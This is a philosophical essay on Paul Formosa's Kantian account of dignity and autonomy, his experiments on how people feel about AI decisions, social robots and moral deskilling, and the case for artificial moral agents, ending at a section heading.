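# Paul Formosa on Kantian ethics, robot autonomy and artificial moral agents

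## Dignity and autonomy in Formosa's Kantian ethics

Paul Formosa is a moral philosopher who has worked at Macquarie University in Sydney since 2009. His early papers were about evil, including several on Hannah Arendt's idea that the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann did evil in a banal way, and on Immanuel Kant's claim that human nature is radically evil. Kant's account of evil led him to the rest of Kant's moral philosophy, and then to dignity, respect and autonomy. That work led him to study how technology, mainly video games and artificial intelligence (AI), affects people as moral agents. He was founding co-director of the university's Ethics and Agency Research Centre and leads a 2025–2028 Australian Research Council project on generative AI and the creative industries.

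Formosa argues that social robots can strengthen human autonomy as well as weaken it. He and his colleague Malcolm Ryan also argue that there are good reasons to build machines that make moral judgments. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what autonomy is and what respecting a person requires. He developed his answers to both questions as an interpreter of Kant.

### The Formula of Humanity and two kinds of dignity

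Kant held that morality rests on a categorical imperative, a command that binds people whatever they want. One of his several formulations, the Formula of Universal Law, requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Another, the Formula of Humanity, requires them to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home but does the driver no wrong, since the driver has agreed to the fare and has their own purposes in taking it. But someone who borrows money on a promise they never intend to keep uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot agree to terms that the borrower hides.

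Kant presented the formulas as versions of one law. In *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection* (2017), Formosa instead makes the Formula of Humanity his core principle and treats it as distinct from Universal Law. Part of its attraction is that people, including Kant, find it the most intuitive formula. It also has a subject matter, whereas Universal Law tests only the form of a principle. That test gives some odd results. A plan to play tennis on Sunday mornings because everyone else is in church fails it, since the plan would collapse if everybody adopted it, yet the player wrongs nobody. The Formula of Humanity concerns the people affected by an action, particularly their capacity to act on reasons. Formosa stresses that this capacity is vulnerable, since it develops, fluctuates and often declines. We must therefore help others to reach their ends and develop their rational powers, as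 well as refrain from controlling them with lies, force and intimidation.

Formosa distinguishes two kinds of dignity, following a 2014 paper he wrote with the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie. Status dignity is the worth that all beings with a latent or developed capacity for morality have because of that capacity. It is the kind meant in "everyone has dignity", and it obliges others to follow the Formula of Humanity. Everyone who has it has it equally, so a torturer has as much as the victim. Achievement dignity is the worth that such beings should aspire to by living virtuously. It comes in degrees and people can lose it, as in "she lost her dignity". A torturer has very little of it.

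Some critics think we should stop using the word "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept that respect for persons and their autonomy could replace without loss, and the psychologist Steven Pinker called it squishy and subjective. Formosa thinks the best reply is to develop a conception of dignity that is coherent and useful. That seems enough to answer Pinker, but it is a weaker reply to Macklin, who could accept everything Formosa says about status dignity and still say that it is respect for persons under another name. Formosa could respond that the status explains why the respect is owed, that it covers people whose rational capacities are undeveloped or failing, and that "respect for autonomy" has no obvious counterpart to achievement dignity.

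### What it takes to govern yourself

Status dignity rests on having a capacity for self-government, which is different from using it well. Kant and modern writers use different vocabulary here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, from personal autonomy, which people can show in any part of their lives, such as choosing a career. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought the two were only very indirectly related and credited Kant only with the idea of moral autonomy.

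Theories of personal autonomy differ on whether it matters what a person chooses. Procedural theories hold that only how the person chooses matters. The best known grew out of Harry Frankfurt's observation in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. A person addicted to a drug, for example, may want the drug and also want to stop wanting it. On this theory, a choice is a person's own if it agrees with the higher-order desires they endorse on reflection. Oppressive socialisation poses a problem for this view. Suppose a woman grows up learning that her worth lies in her looks, reflects at length, and wholeheartedly endorses spending her savings on cosmetic surgery. She has followed the procedure, but her upbringing also gave her the higher-order desires behind her endorsement.

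Substantive theories therefore put conditions on the content of choices or on the values behind them. In strong versions, a choice is autonomous only if it aims at something objectively good. This resolves the surgery case, but it is hard to see why choosing good things should amount to governing oneself, and it may leave people little room for their own view of a good life. Weak versions set looser limits, for instance by requiring that the person have self-respect and self-esteem. Formosa gives a counterexample to this version in *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy* (2013). Angela and Betty both believe that their worth depends solely on looking conventionally beautiful. Betty meets the standard and has plenty of self-esteem, while Angela misses it and has very little. The theory implies that Betty is autonomous and Angela is not, although the same oppressive belief governs both.

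Formosa's own proposal is a weak substantive theory with a Kantian condition, but it faces an obstacle because Kant seems to have no place for personal autonomy. Jeremy Waldron had considered whether Kant's account of happiness could provide one, but Kant classed the pursuit of happiness as heteronomy, rule by something other than one's own reason. Taylor (2005), in *Kantian Personal Autonomy*, tried to find a place for it in the duties to perfect oneself and to care for others. Formosa objects that this still treats ordinary permissible projects, the main concern of personal autonomy, as heteronomous.

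Formosa's solution is to look at the order of a person's commitments. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant wrote that human beings care about both their own happiness and morality, and that what matters is which they make the condition of the other. Suppose someone wants to spend the weekend painting a landscape. If they would give up the plan if it meant wronging somebody, their desire is conditional on respect for persons and the choice is autonomous, even though the wish to paint came from temperament and upbringing. If they would go ahead regardless, they have put the desire first. Formosa compares the condition to "safety first", a rule that does not itself motivate anyone to act but requires a check before they do. Because this condition leaves so much open, the theory does not dictate how to live. The theory also explains what is wrong with Betty, who respects herself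 for the wrong reason, since her self-respect depends on how she ranks and would vanish with her looks.

A ruthless careerist who has thought hard about what she wants and pursues it with great skill fails Formosa's test for autonomy, since the dignity of others does not limit her plans. A follower of Frankfurt would answer that she governs herself well, and that Formosa has built good conduct into the definition of self-government. The paper contains a partial reply. Kant traced the craving for superiority to societies that teach people to measure worth by power, money and status, so someone with that craving is in much the same position as Betty. But this reply is less convincing if the careerist has seen through that teaching and carries on anyway. The disagreement is then about whether reason itself commits a person to valuing others, and only someone who already accepts much of Kant's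 ethics will side with Formosa.

The paper's account of socialisation depends less on Kant. To will autonomously, a person needs what Formosa calls autonomy competences. These include the abilities to reason, imagine and judge, and attitudes of respect, love and esteem for oneself and others. Other people can encourage or discourage all of these. Contempt from others, for example, makes self-respect harder to keep, but Formosa insists that such treatment influences autonomy without determining it, and that the person's status dignity remains intact.

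That strand carries over into his work on technology. His *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (2021) draws on several theories and does not rest on the "dignity first" condition. On its account, autonomy requires competency and authenticity. People meet the competency condition if they have the skills and self-attitudes needed for self-government, such as critical reflection, self-respect and self-trust. They meet the authenticity condition if the values and desires they act on are their own and not the result of manipulation or oppression. A person can meet either condition without the other. Someone who has been brainwashed may reason impeccably from values that somebody else planted, and people may be too unsure of themselves to act on values that are their own.

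Even both together may not be enough for full autonomy. Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life, with enough food to survive. He can decide when to eat, whether to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear. His mind may be sound and his wishes his own, but none of his options would let him shape a life. Full autonomy also needs an adequate range of worthwhile options.

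Engineers use "autonomy" in a much less demanding sense, to mean a computer's ability to respond to its surroundings using a complex algorithm without real-time human input. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around a chair is autonomous in this sense. This requires no values, reflection or life to lead, so a machine can gain any amount of it without coming closer to the kind of autonomy that grounds dignity. The machine can still affect human autonomy, for example by manipulating its user or treating them with apparent disrespect.

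### Two experiments on dignity

If dignity requires us to treat people as reasoning beings and not as things, letting software make decisions about them seems an obvious risk to their dignity. In a study funded by Facebook, Formosa and colleagues in management, psychology, computing and bioethics tested how such decisions feel to the people they affect.

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) wrote twenty short vignettes for *Medical AI and human dignity*. In each, the reader is a patient and either a health professional or an "AI healthcare app" makes a decision. The vignettes covered five scenarios, three about diagnosis (an anxiety disorder, macular disease, skin cancer) and two about scarce treatment (a kidney, a ventilator), and each scenario could end well or badly. The researchers recruited 743 North Americans and kept the 478 who passed attention checks. These participants completed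 two or three vignettes each, giving 1,191 observations. After every vignette, they rated how far the decision maker had treated them with dignity and respect, which psychologists call interactional justice, and whether it had treated them like an object. They also rated their trust, their satisfaction with the outcome, and how appropriate it was for that decision maker to decide.

The personnel study had much the same design. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) asked 446 people, out of 638 recruited, to imagine working for a professional services firm in which a manager or an algorithm decided about hiring, training, bonuses, work allocation, promotion or dismissal. The 24 vignettes covered every combination of the six functions, two deciders and two outcomes. Participants completed 1,059 vignettes in total, and the comparison of group means uses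 the 759 with complete data. The manager and the algorithm based their decisions on the same data.

Mean scores on the two measures closest to dignity, both on a scale from 1 to 5, come from Formosa and colleagues for the medical rows and from Bankins and colleagues for personnel:

| | Human, good outcome | Human, bad outcome | AI, good outcome | AI, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt dehumanised: diagnosis | 2.50 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
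| Felt dehumanised: scarce treatment | 2.62 | 3.01 | 3.31 | 3.52 |
| Felt dehumanised: personnel | 2.53 | 3.05 | 3.42 | 3.62 |
| Felt respected: diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.55 | 3.39 | 3.14 |
| Felt respected: scarce treatment | 3.55 | 3.06 | 3.37 | 2.80 |
| Felt respected: personnel | 3.88 | 3.06 | 3.29 | 2.92 |

People felt noticeably more dehumanised by AI than by humans in every comparison. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations for a good diagnosis and 0.9 for a good personnel decision. In the medical study, differences among the eight groups (defined by decider, outcome and type of decision) account for 12% of the variation in feelings of dehumanisation, 7% in felt respect, and between 8% and 12% in trust, satisfaction and appropriateness. In the personnel study, the figures are 18% for both dehumanisation and respect, 14% for appropriateness and 13% for trust. These personnel figures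 are somewhat uncertain because the printed test statistics have only 182 residual degrees of freedom, far too few for 759 observations.

Respect and dehumanisation did not always move in opposite directions. Employees felt more respected by an algorithm that gave them what they wanted than by a manager who turned them down (3.29 against 3.06), but they also felt more dehumanised by it (3.42 against 3.05). Patients who got a ventilator or kidney from an app likewise felt more like objects than patients whom a human refused. When the outcome of a decision about scarce treatment was the same, human and AI did not differ significantly on respect. The outcome mattered more than who decided in allocation, and the reverse was true in diagnosis.

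### What feeling like an object can show

Formosa and colleagues connect the results to Kant's contrast between price and dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but persons have dignity and cannot be replaced in this way. On this reading, patients who complain that an app has turned them into a number are objecting to being put on a common scale with everyone else.

The link is suggestive, but the feeling is weak evidence that anyone has broken the Formula of Humanity. That principle concerns how a person is treated, and the ratings shifted with outcomes even where the treatment stayed the same. In the personnel study, participants praised decisions as data-driven twice as often when the outcome was good, and complained of flawed or missing data more than twice as often when it was bad. People can also feel well treated when they are not. Successful deception depends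 on this, so a flattering and manipulative app might score very well on both scales. People can feel like a number when humans make the decision, too. One participant wrote of being "treated as a number in an equation" by a human professional who had withheld treatment. When there is one ventilator and several patients, somebody has to compare their claims, and doing so by a rule that applies equally to all is arguably a way of respecting each of them.

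Only an agent with ends can use someone merely as a means, and a diagnostic app has no ends. A fair number of participants noticed this. About 13% of the coded comments on AI personnel decisions said that the decision was neither respectful nor disrespectful, or neither fair nor unfair, compared with 2% to 3% of comments on human decisions. Any Kantian complaint is against the hospital or employer that put the system in place, and it depends on whether the organization gives reasons and hears appeals, and whether people would agree to the arrangement if they understood it. The vignettes don't include any of this information.

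The feelings matter for different reasons. If self-respect depends partly on recognition from others, as Formosa argued in 2013, then institutions that regularly make people feel like objects may erode their self-respect, one of the competences autonomy requires, whether or not they violate anyone's status. An employer who knows that staff find a system degrading and does nothing about it has also begun to treat them badly, regardless of what the software does. The experiments cannot show that such erosion happens, because they record one-off reactions to imagined cases. They also predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since.

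Drawing practical advice from this work, Formosa told The Lighthouse, in *How can humans keep their dignity, when handing decisions over to AI?*, that people generally prefer "assistive" AI, where a clinician stays in the process, to AI that decides alone. Other surveys support this. His own experiment showed a preference for humans over AI but did not test assistive AI.

### How Kantian the work on AI is

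Formosa's applied work is not very Kantian, if that means deriving conclusions from the Formula of Humanity. The medical paper includes a passage on price and dignity, and the personnel paper does not use Kant, but both rely on organisational psychology's account of interactional justice. The abstracts listed on PhilArchive show a similar range of approaches. Formosa's work on cybersecurity uses general principles, including beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, and a study of artificial social agents uses similar ones. A paper on generative AI and citizenship starts from deliberative democracy. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he and Siavosh Sahebi chose the capabilities approach for global justice, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be.

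Formosa's arguments about AI draw on Kant more for their concerns than for their premises. Dignity, respect and self-government recur, usually in a form that a utilitarian or a follower of Frankfurt could accept. This makes the arguments easier for non-Kantians to accept, and it means that an objection to Kant's ethics, such as the one about the careerist, does not automatically count against the arguments about AI. Those must be judged on their own evidence about what machines do to people.

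## How social robots affect human autonomy and moral skill

Writers on AI ethics often assume that when a person delegates a decision to a machine, the machine gains whatever autonomy the person gives up. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, attributes this view to Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who warned in 2019 that growing machine autonomy might undermine human autonomy. Floridi and Cowls wanted people to keep the power to decide what to delegate, and they accepted that some benefits are worth a loss of control. Unlike them, Formosa thinks that delegating often doesn't reduce a person's autonomy at all, and that when it does, choosing freely to delegate doesn't prevent the loss.

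Formosa writes about social robots, meaning robots that can interact socially with people and that people tend to treat as agents. He expects them to influence people more than other technology does because they are physically present and use gaze, gesture and tone of voice, though much of what he writes also applies to software.

### Sally's tea and Sam's tie

Formosa borrows a distinction between three designs from the roboethicists Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin. With an opt-in design, the robot acts only if the user tells it to. With an opt-out design, it acts unless the user stops it. With a no-way-out design, it acts whatever the user wants. One robot can combine all three if, for example, it recommends clothes only on request, calls an ambulance after an apparent fall unless the user cancels within ten seconds, and always sends its location to the manufacturer.

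Formosa's main example is Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself. She would like tea while she reads her novel, but with nobody to make it, she cannot even adopt that as a goal. Then she gets a robot that makes tea and brings it to her. She opts in by asking for the tea, but after that she has no say in how the robot crosses the room or avoids the cat's tail. A remote-controlled robot would give her more decisions to make, but she would spend her reading time steering it. Autonomy depends partly on being free to do what one values, not just on how many decisions one makes. Sally values reading her novel, so she gains autonomy by leaving the navigation to the robot.

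Sam is a businessman whose robot checks his schedule, picks a suitable shirt and tie, and orders a taxi to get him to his meeting five minutes early. He uses the time saved to read documents for the meeting. Unlike Sally's robot, which carries out a goal she set, Sam's sets some minor goals for him. Formosa also counts this as a gain, because Sam cares more about the documents than about his tie.

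Sally's case is more convincing than Sam's. Her robot gives her an option she did not have, which is what Raz's man in the pit needed. But Formosa compares having the robot with having no help. If it replaces a carer who brought her tea and stayed to talk, Sally may lose more than she gains. Sam already had all his options and gains only time. That makes him more autonomous if he spends the time on something he values more than what he gave up, but if he enjoyed choosing his ties, he might reasonably want to choose them himself again.

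### What robots can do for and to their users

Formosa thinks robots can support human autonomy in three ways. First, they can give people more valuable ends to pursue. Second, they can strengthen autonomy competencies, for example by encouraging someone who has little self-trust. The evidence he cites for this is thin. A 2019 review of social robots for older adults found few high-quality studies and some signs of less agitation, anxiety and loneliness. In a 2018 experiment, people had lower self-esteem after a robot rejected them than after it accepted them, which suggests that robots can damage self-attitudes as well as support them. Third, he thinks robots can help people make more authentic choices. He imagines a robot that detects from a user's face, speech and breath that they are overcome by emotion, and delays any command with serious consequences until they have had time to calm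 down.

Each benefit has a corresponding harm. A robot that decides whom its user dates, or which school the user's child attends, leaves the user with fewer important ends of their own. Children who learn from robots instead of skilled teachers may develop weaker autonomy competencies, although Formosa notes there is little evidence either way and that a robot may be better than no teacher. Robots can also make people's choices less authentic by reinforcing oppressive norms. UNESCO reported in 2019 that Apple's voice assistant Siri had at one point answered a sexual insult with "I'd blush if I could".

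Formosa adds two harms that have no matching benefit. First, dependence on a robot makes a person's autonomy vulnerable in a new way. If Sally relies on a robot for her tea, a bad firmware update could leave her without it, and the company that supplies the update is motivated by profit, whereas her family might help because they care about her. Second, robots can disrespect autonomy, for example by detecting that their owner is depressed and using this to sell them an upgrade. The company that designed the sales pitch directly violates Kant's Formula of Humanity.

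Robots will influence their users even when nobody designs them to exploit anyone. To separate acceptable influence from manipulation, Formosa uses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's distinction between two kinds of nudge. The first kind prompts reflection, as when a robot lists the pros and cons of a decision or points out a likely bias. The second bypasses reflection, as when a shop puts a product at eye level to sell more of it. Formosa considers the first kind much less worrying, though he allows that the second may sometimes be justified.

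Formosa suggests that a robot could first bolster a user's sense of self-worth and then alert them to biases in their reasoning, because people are more open to criticism after some affirmation. The alert prompts reflection, but the praise affects the user without their thinking about it. The example shows how hard it is to keep these two kinds of influence apart. A robot that first explained what it was about to do would avoid this problem, though the praise might then be less effective.

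The same difficulty affects Formosa's suggestion that a robot might foster self-respect by seeming to regard the user as someone with authority over their own life. He later reports the worry that such appearances are deceptive and therefore disrespectful. Self-respect that depends on a machine's apparent regard also seems as fragile as Betty's, which depended on her looks. A robot that helps its user succeed at something difficult would give them a better reason for self-trust.

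### Can small choices be left to machines?

Formosa advises users to delegate trivial decisions and be careful with significant ones, but he gives no test for telling them apart. In Sam's case, he relies on Sam's own ranking, in which choosing a tie is less valuable. By that standard, a father who regards choosing his daughter's school as a chore loses nothing if the robot does it. Yet Formosa holds that anyone who delegates such a decision loses some autonomy, even if they opted in and the robot chose well. He must therefore think that some choices matter to a person's life whether or not the person cares about them. This view is defensible and close to Raz's, but a follower of Frankfurt would reject it if the father had endorsed the arrangement on reflection, so the paper is less neutral between theories of autonomy on this point than it appears.

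The three designs also describe what users can do, which may be very different from what they actually do. Formosa acknowledges this when he discusses automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. His example is Corti, software that monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible heart attack. The operator decides whether to act on the alert, but an operator who always follows it has in effect handed the decision over. Testing whether a system leaves people in control would require checking how often they reject its advice, and whether they do so when the advice is bad.

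In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Israel, raises the further difficulty that trivial decisions may be practice for important ones. Ferdman draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 analysis of industrial automation. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who step in only when something goes wrong lose the routine practice that would have prepared them for it. Ferdman thinks that someone who asks an assistant how to plan the day or fill a free hour may be less able to judge what to do about a career or a marriage. Formosa warns that skills may decay if people often delegate significant decisions. Ferdman's argument also applies to trivial decisions, such as those about Sam's ties and taxis, if people delegate enough of them.

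Ferdman describes the result as a change from forming plans to following them. Forming a plan means choosing one option among several and coordinating it with one's other aims and with other people. Someone who accepts an assistant's schedule each morning does much less of this, even if the schedule suits them perfectly. This description seems right for people who accept whatever the assistant proposes, but it is less convincing for someone who asks for a plan, rejects half of it and rearranges the rest, since that person is still choosing and coordinating. Ferdman accepts that delegating some planning does no harm if it enables people to use their capacities elsewhere, but worries about a single product that takes over writing, searching, navigating, scheduling and advice.

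Formosa assumed in his paper that robots would have narrow AI, specialised for particular tasks, because he did not expect general AI in the near future. That assumption made it easier to believe that delegation would stay within limits, since a tea-making robot cannot give advice about marriage, whereas a chatbot answers questions about both tea and marriage. Ferdman cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which heavy users of language models turned to them for social validation, self-regulation and guidance about relationships, and a 2025 report that ranked "organizing my life" and "finding purpose" second and third among uses of these models.

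These findings show that people now delegate the kind of decision Formosa wanted them to keep, but do not measure how this affects their autonomy. A 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Microsoft Research and Hank Lee of Carnegie Mellon University comes somewhat closer. According to Communications of the ACM, workers said that generative AI made tasks feel easier, and the researchers found that the workers were ceding problem-solving to the system. Someone who gives up a dull task to concentrate on a harder one would also say that tasks felt easier, so the survey does not show how many workers were in Sam's position and how many were in the father's.

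### Moral deskilling

In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the worry about lost skills to ethics and called the problem "moral deskilling". Factory machines had eroded craft skills by removing the need to practise them. Vallor argued that moral skills are vulnerable in the same way, because people become patient, fair or brave by dealing with situations that call for it. A man who leaves the care of his ageing mother to a robot avoids much frustration but misses many chances to learn patience. Formosa accepts the worry and extends it to autonomy competencies and social skills. Someone used to a robot that demands nothing in return may become worse at the give and take of human friendship.

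Most of the evidence for deskilling concerns abilities other than moral skill. In a 2025 study of colonoscopy, the rate at which doctors detected precancerous lesions without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had been working with it. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall, and spotting a lesion is a perceptual skill. Ferdman goes further, writing that dependence on AI in healthcare has weakened ethical sensitivity and moral judgement, and cites several medical sources, including the review by Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*. A commentary from the University of Cape Town, *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025), is more cautious. It starts from recordings that showed more brain activity in people who wrote essays unaided, and asks whether compassion and moral reasoning might also weaken from disuse.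 The question is reasonable, but essay-writing experiments can't answer it.

Formosa's work offers three replies to Vallor. People can limit what they delegate, use machines as advisers while making the decisions themselves, and train their moral skills by other means, including video games.

Ferdman's structural argument targets the first reply. An assistant is always available, offers further help after each answer, and may be provided by an employer or a school. Resisting it takes willpower, which Ferdman regards as one of the capacities at risk, so it is unrealistic to expect people to resist individually. Formosa also recommends better design and regulation, but he addresses his advice on what to delegate to users, on the ground that they control it. How much control they have varies a lot. Sam can tell his robot to leave the ties alone, but an employee whose firm has automated half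 of a job cannot choose to take that work back.

In *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Meaningful Work* (2023), Formosa and the management scholar Sarah Bankins distinguish three ways of using AI in a job. It can take over some of a worker's tasks, leave the worker to tend the machine, or amplify what the worker can do. They examine how each affects what makes work meaningful, including using one's skills and having some autonomy. A copywriter who now spends the day correcting a chatbot's drafts may keep her salary and title but lose most of the practice that made her good at writing. She might improve if she used the same chatbot to find weaknesses in her own drafts, but her employer may well decide how she uses it.

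That contrast is also relevant to the second reply, because the chatbot in the better version of the job is an adviser. A learner who asks a machine to explain a mistake and then tries again is still practising, unlike one who asks for the finished answer. Advice therefore plausibly damages skill less than replacement does, though it may still do some damage if the user turns to the adviser every time.

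Ferdman doubts that a product whose purpose is to give advice would step back as the learner improves, as a good mentor does. Designers could change this, and Ferdman suggests time limits, prompts to talk to other people, and assistants presented as a way to practise planning. Formosa could accept all these suggestions, since he too wants designs that encourage critical reflection.

### Training moral skill with video games

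Formosa has done the most practical work on the third reply. In many games, players choose between right and wrong, but Ryan, Staines and Formosa (2017), in *Focus, Sensitivity, Judgement, Action*, argue that moral expertise takes more than judging such cases. Adapting a model by the psychologist James Rest, they distinguish four skills. Moral focus is the commitment to give moral concerns priority, sensitivity is the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judgement is working out what is right, and action is managing to do it. A nurse might fail a frightened patient by not caring, not noticing the fear, misjudging what would help, or knowing what to do but putting it off until her shift ends. Their later "Morality Play" model applies this to designing games that teach, combining instruction, practice and reflection.

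Sensitivity is the hardest of the four to exercise in a typical game, because a screen with two labelled options already shows the player where the moral choice is. Critics also often find this skill missing in Kant, whose ethics can look like a procedure for testing principles. Formosa's *A Kantian approach to education for moral sensitivity* (2022) divides it into seven aspects and finds resources in Kant for training it. Kant told people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because seeing suffering there would develop the sympathy they need. If he is right, a robot that takes over the care of the sick removes one of the places where healthy people learn to notice what others need.

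To see how people handle moral guidance from software, the group built a game called *The Great Fire*. The player is Frankie, an usher in a small Australian town in the 1940s who must deal with a murderous psychopath. A meter at the top of the screen runs from 100 Good to 100 Evil, and seven of the choices move it by 15 points. In *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames*, Formosa, Ryan and colleagues (2021) gave 12 students a meter whose labels matched common moral intuitions. Another 13 students had the labels reversed, so that kicking a harmless dog earned 15 points for Good. The researchers then interviewed the players, alone or in small groups, and sorted their remarks by theme.

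| Attitude to the meter | Share of remarks, intuitive labels | Share of remarks, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| A moral guide | 32.6% | 11.5% |
| A score | 18.5% | 41.6% |

Nearly half of the remarks about the meter were about ignoring or rejecting it. Under both versions, players explained their choices most often with moral reasons (39.3% of remarks overall), ahead of emotional ones (24.1%). One player with reversed labels picked every option marked "good", including kicking the dog, but such obedience was rare. The percentages are only a rough guide to how players talked about the game, because there were just 25 participants, mostly aged about 20, and they were reporting on their own motives.

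*The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games* (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment on what players did. According to *Good vs evil* (Thwaites, 2023), Macquarie's account of the research, players generally ignored the meter when the right choice was clear. They did not steal more when theft was labelled as good, although about 10% stole anyway. The meter did influence them when the choice was ambiguous. In one such dilemma, the player's boss is standing on a chair with a noose around his neck, and the player must decide whether to kill him by kicking the chair away to save three strangers. A group of 42 students who played without a meter were evenly split on this choice. According to Kotaku Australia, Ryan has put the largest effect in dilemmas of this type at about 20%.

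This is reassuring about crude attempts to corrupt people, but less so about machines as moral advisers. The meter influenced players on the questions they found hardest, even though it gave no reasons and had no record of being right. People are also most likely to want advice on those questions, and a fluent chatbot that gives reasons could well have a stronger effect. Some players reported that the label made them stop and consider the other side, which is how Formosa hopes a reflective nudge will work. But a changed choice doesn't by itself show whether the player reflected or deferred to the meter.

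The meter studies also don't show that games build moral skill. They record choices and attitudes in a single session of about half an hour, and don't test whether players became more sensitive or better at judging afterwards. Ryan, Formosa and colleagues acknowledge in *Measuring Morality in Videogames Research* that there has been little experimental evaluation in this field, partly because moral engagement is hard to measure. Ferdman, who holds that people acquire such skills together with others who value them, would also doubt that a person playing alone could learn much. A school could meet that objection by having a class play the game and then debate whether to kick away the chair.

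## Whether machines should make moral decisions

A driverless car that is about to crash has to brake or swerve before its passenger has time to choose. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), argue that some machines in positions like this should make moral judgments. They were replying to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two ethicists at Delft University of Technology, whose *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) rejected the usual reasons for building such machines.

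### The case for safe machines

Supporters of artificial moral agents (AMAs) argue that robots need moral reasoning because they are entering hospitals, homes and armies, where they can hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that almost any machine can hurt someone, so by this argument phones and kettles would need moral reasoning too. People already handle dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where they use them. For example, they fit lift doors with sensors that stop them closing on passengers, and they keep chainsaws out of daycare centres.

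A machine can also work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role, just as a therapy dog in a care home needs training but not ethics. Corti, the emergency-call software, leaves the decision to the operator. Unpredictable machines need not be a problem either. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not predict its next move, but this did no harm because it could only play Go.

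Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also found the other reasons for building moral machines unconvincing. They thought it makes little sense to say that a machine needs morals because it is unpredictable and then ask the public to trust it. Anyone who claims that machines would be morally better than people needs a standard of right and wrong, and philosophers dispute every proposed standard. The word "moral" may also lead users to believe that a robot cares about them. They called for a moratorium on selling robots with supposed ethical reasoning skills while academics studied the issues, and they put the burden of proof on those who want to build such robots.

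### Four levels of moral machine

Formosa and Ryan define an artificial moral agent (AMA) as a system that takes in information from its surroundings (interactivity), makes ethical judgments without real-time human input (autonomy), and acts on them in complex and new situations (adaptability). It may be a robot or a program without a body.

Formosa and Ryan use four levels proposed by the philosopher James Moor to decide which machines qualify as artificial moral agents. An ethical impact agent, at level 1, is anything that can help or harm people, such as a kettle that can burn someone's hand. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent, at level 2, because its makers designed it to pay out the right amount, although nothing in its program represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent, at level 3, represents ethical considerations and acts on them. Formosa and Ryan's example is a car that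 cannot avoid a crash, so it counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers into the lane with fewer, because this maximises happiness, which its program treats as right. A full ethical agent, at level 4, would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Formosa and Ryan reserve the term AMA for levels 3 and 4 and mostly defend level 3, so they can set aside whether machines could be conscious. They divide level 3 into 3a, for machines that handle moral problems in one domain, and 3b, for machines that handle them in almost any domain. The car belongs to 3a, as does the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which applies the rules of war to a weapon and is not designed to handle medical confidentiality. Formosa and Ryan thought that engineers could already build simple 3a machines and that 3b was further off. Chatbots that discuss moral problems of every kind have since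 narrowed that gap.

### When safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan argue that safety is enough for a toaster but not for every machine. They hold that a machine may need moral judgment when two conditions are met. First, its inaction would allow harm, one person's safety conflicts with another's, or safety conflicts with some other value, such as autonomy. Second, leaving the decision to a human is impossible or unsuitable, for instance because it would take too long.

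The toaster fails the first part because it is very unlikely to be in a position to rescue anyone or choose between people. A driverless car passes both parts if it has only a second to choose which person to hit. A robot that shares out scarce medicine passes the first part, but whether it passes the second depends on the situation. After a train crash, there may be too few nurses to decide every case, but on a normal evening in an emergency department, a nurse could check the robot's proposals.

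A medication-reminder robot designed only for safety might press a patient to take every pill, even one the patient has thought about and refused. EthEl, a system by the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson, weighs the possible harm against the patient's autonomy. There is usually time to call a doctor, so this case seems to fail the second part. But a robot that reported every refusal would also be intrusive, and many patients would prefer one that didn't report a missed vitamin.

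The second part of the test is looser than it first appears, because Formosa and Ryan also count a human decision as unsuitable if it is "too inefficient" or "unnecessary". A hospital that wanted to employ fewer nurses could describe almost any decision that way.

The condition about inaction also contributes less to the argument than the other two. Formosa and Ryan point out that a merely safe robot won't push anyone into a river but won't pull anyone out either. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, answer that people could keep away from the water or build a separate rescue robot. Such a robot would need to recognise a drowning person, but it would not need ethics, just as a fire sprinkler does not. Moral judgment becomes relevant only if a rescue endangers somebody else or the person does not want it, and the other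 two conditions already cover those cases.

Robbins later developed the AlphaGo point into a proposal for keeping machines out of such situations altogether. He calls it envelopment, which means knowing an AI system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so nobody worries that it will hurt passers-by. For driverless cars, the box would be a zone with special signs and markings and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone outside the zones exposed to more dangerous human drivers. They add that, even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another or an animal could get in.

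### If engineers write the rule in advance

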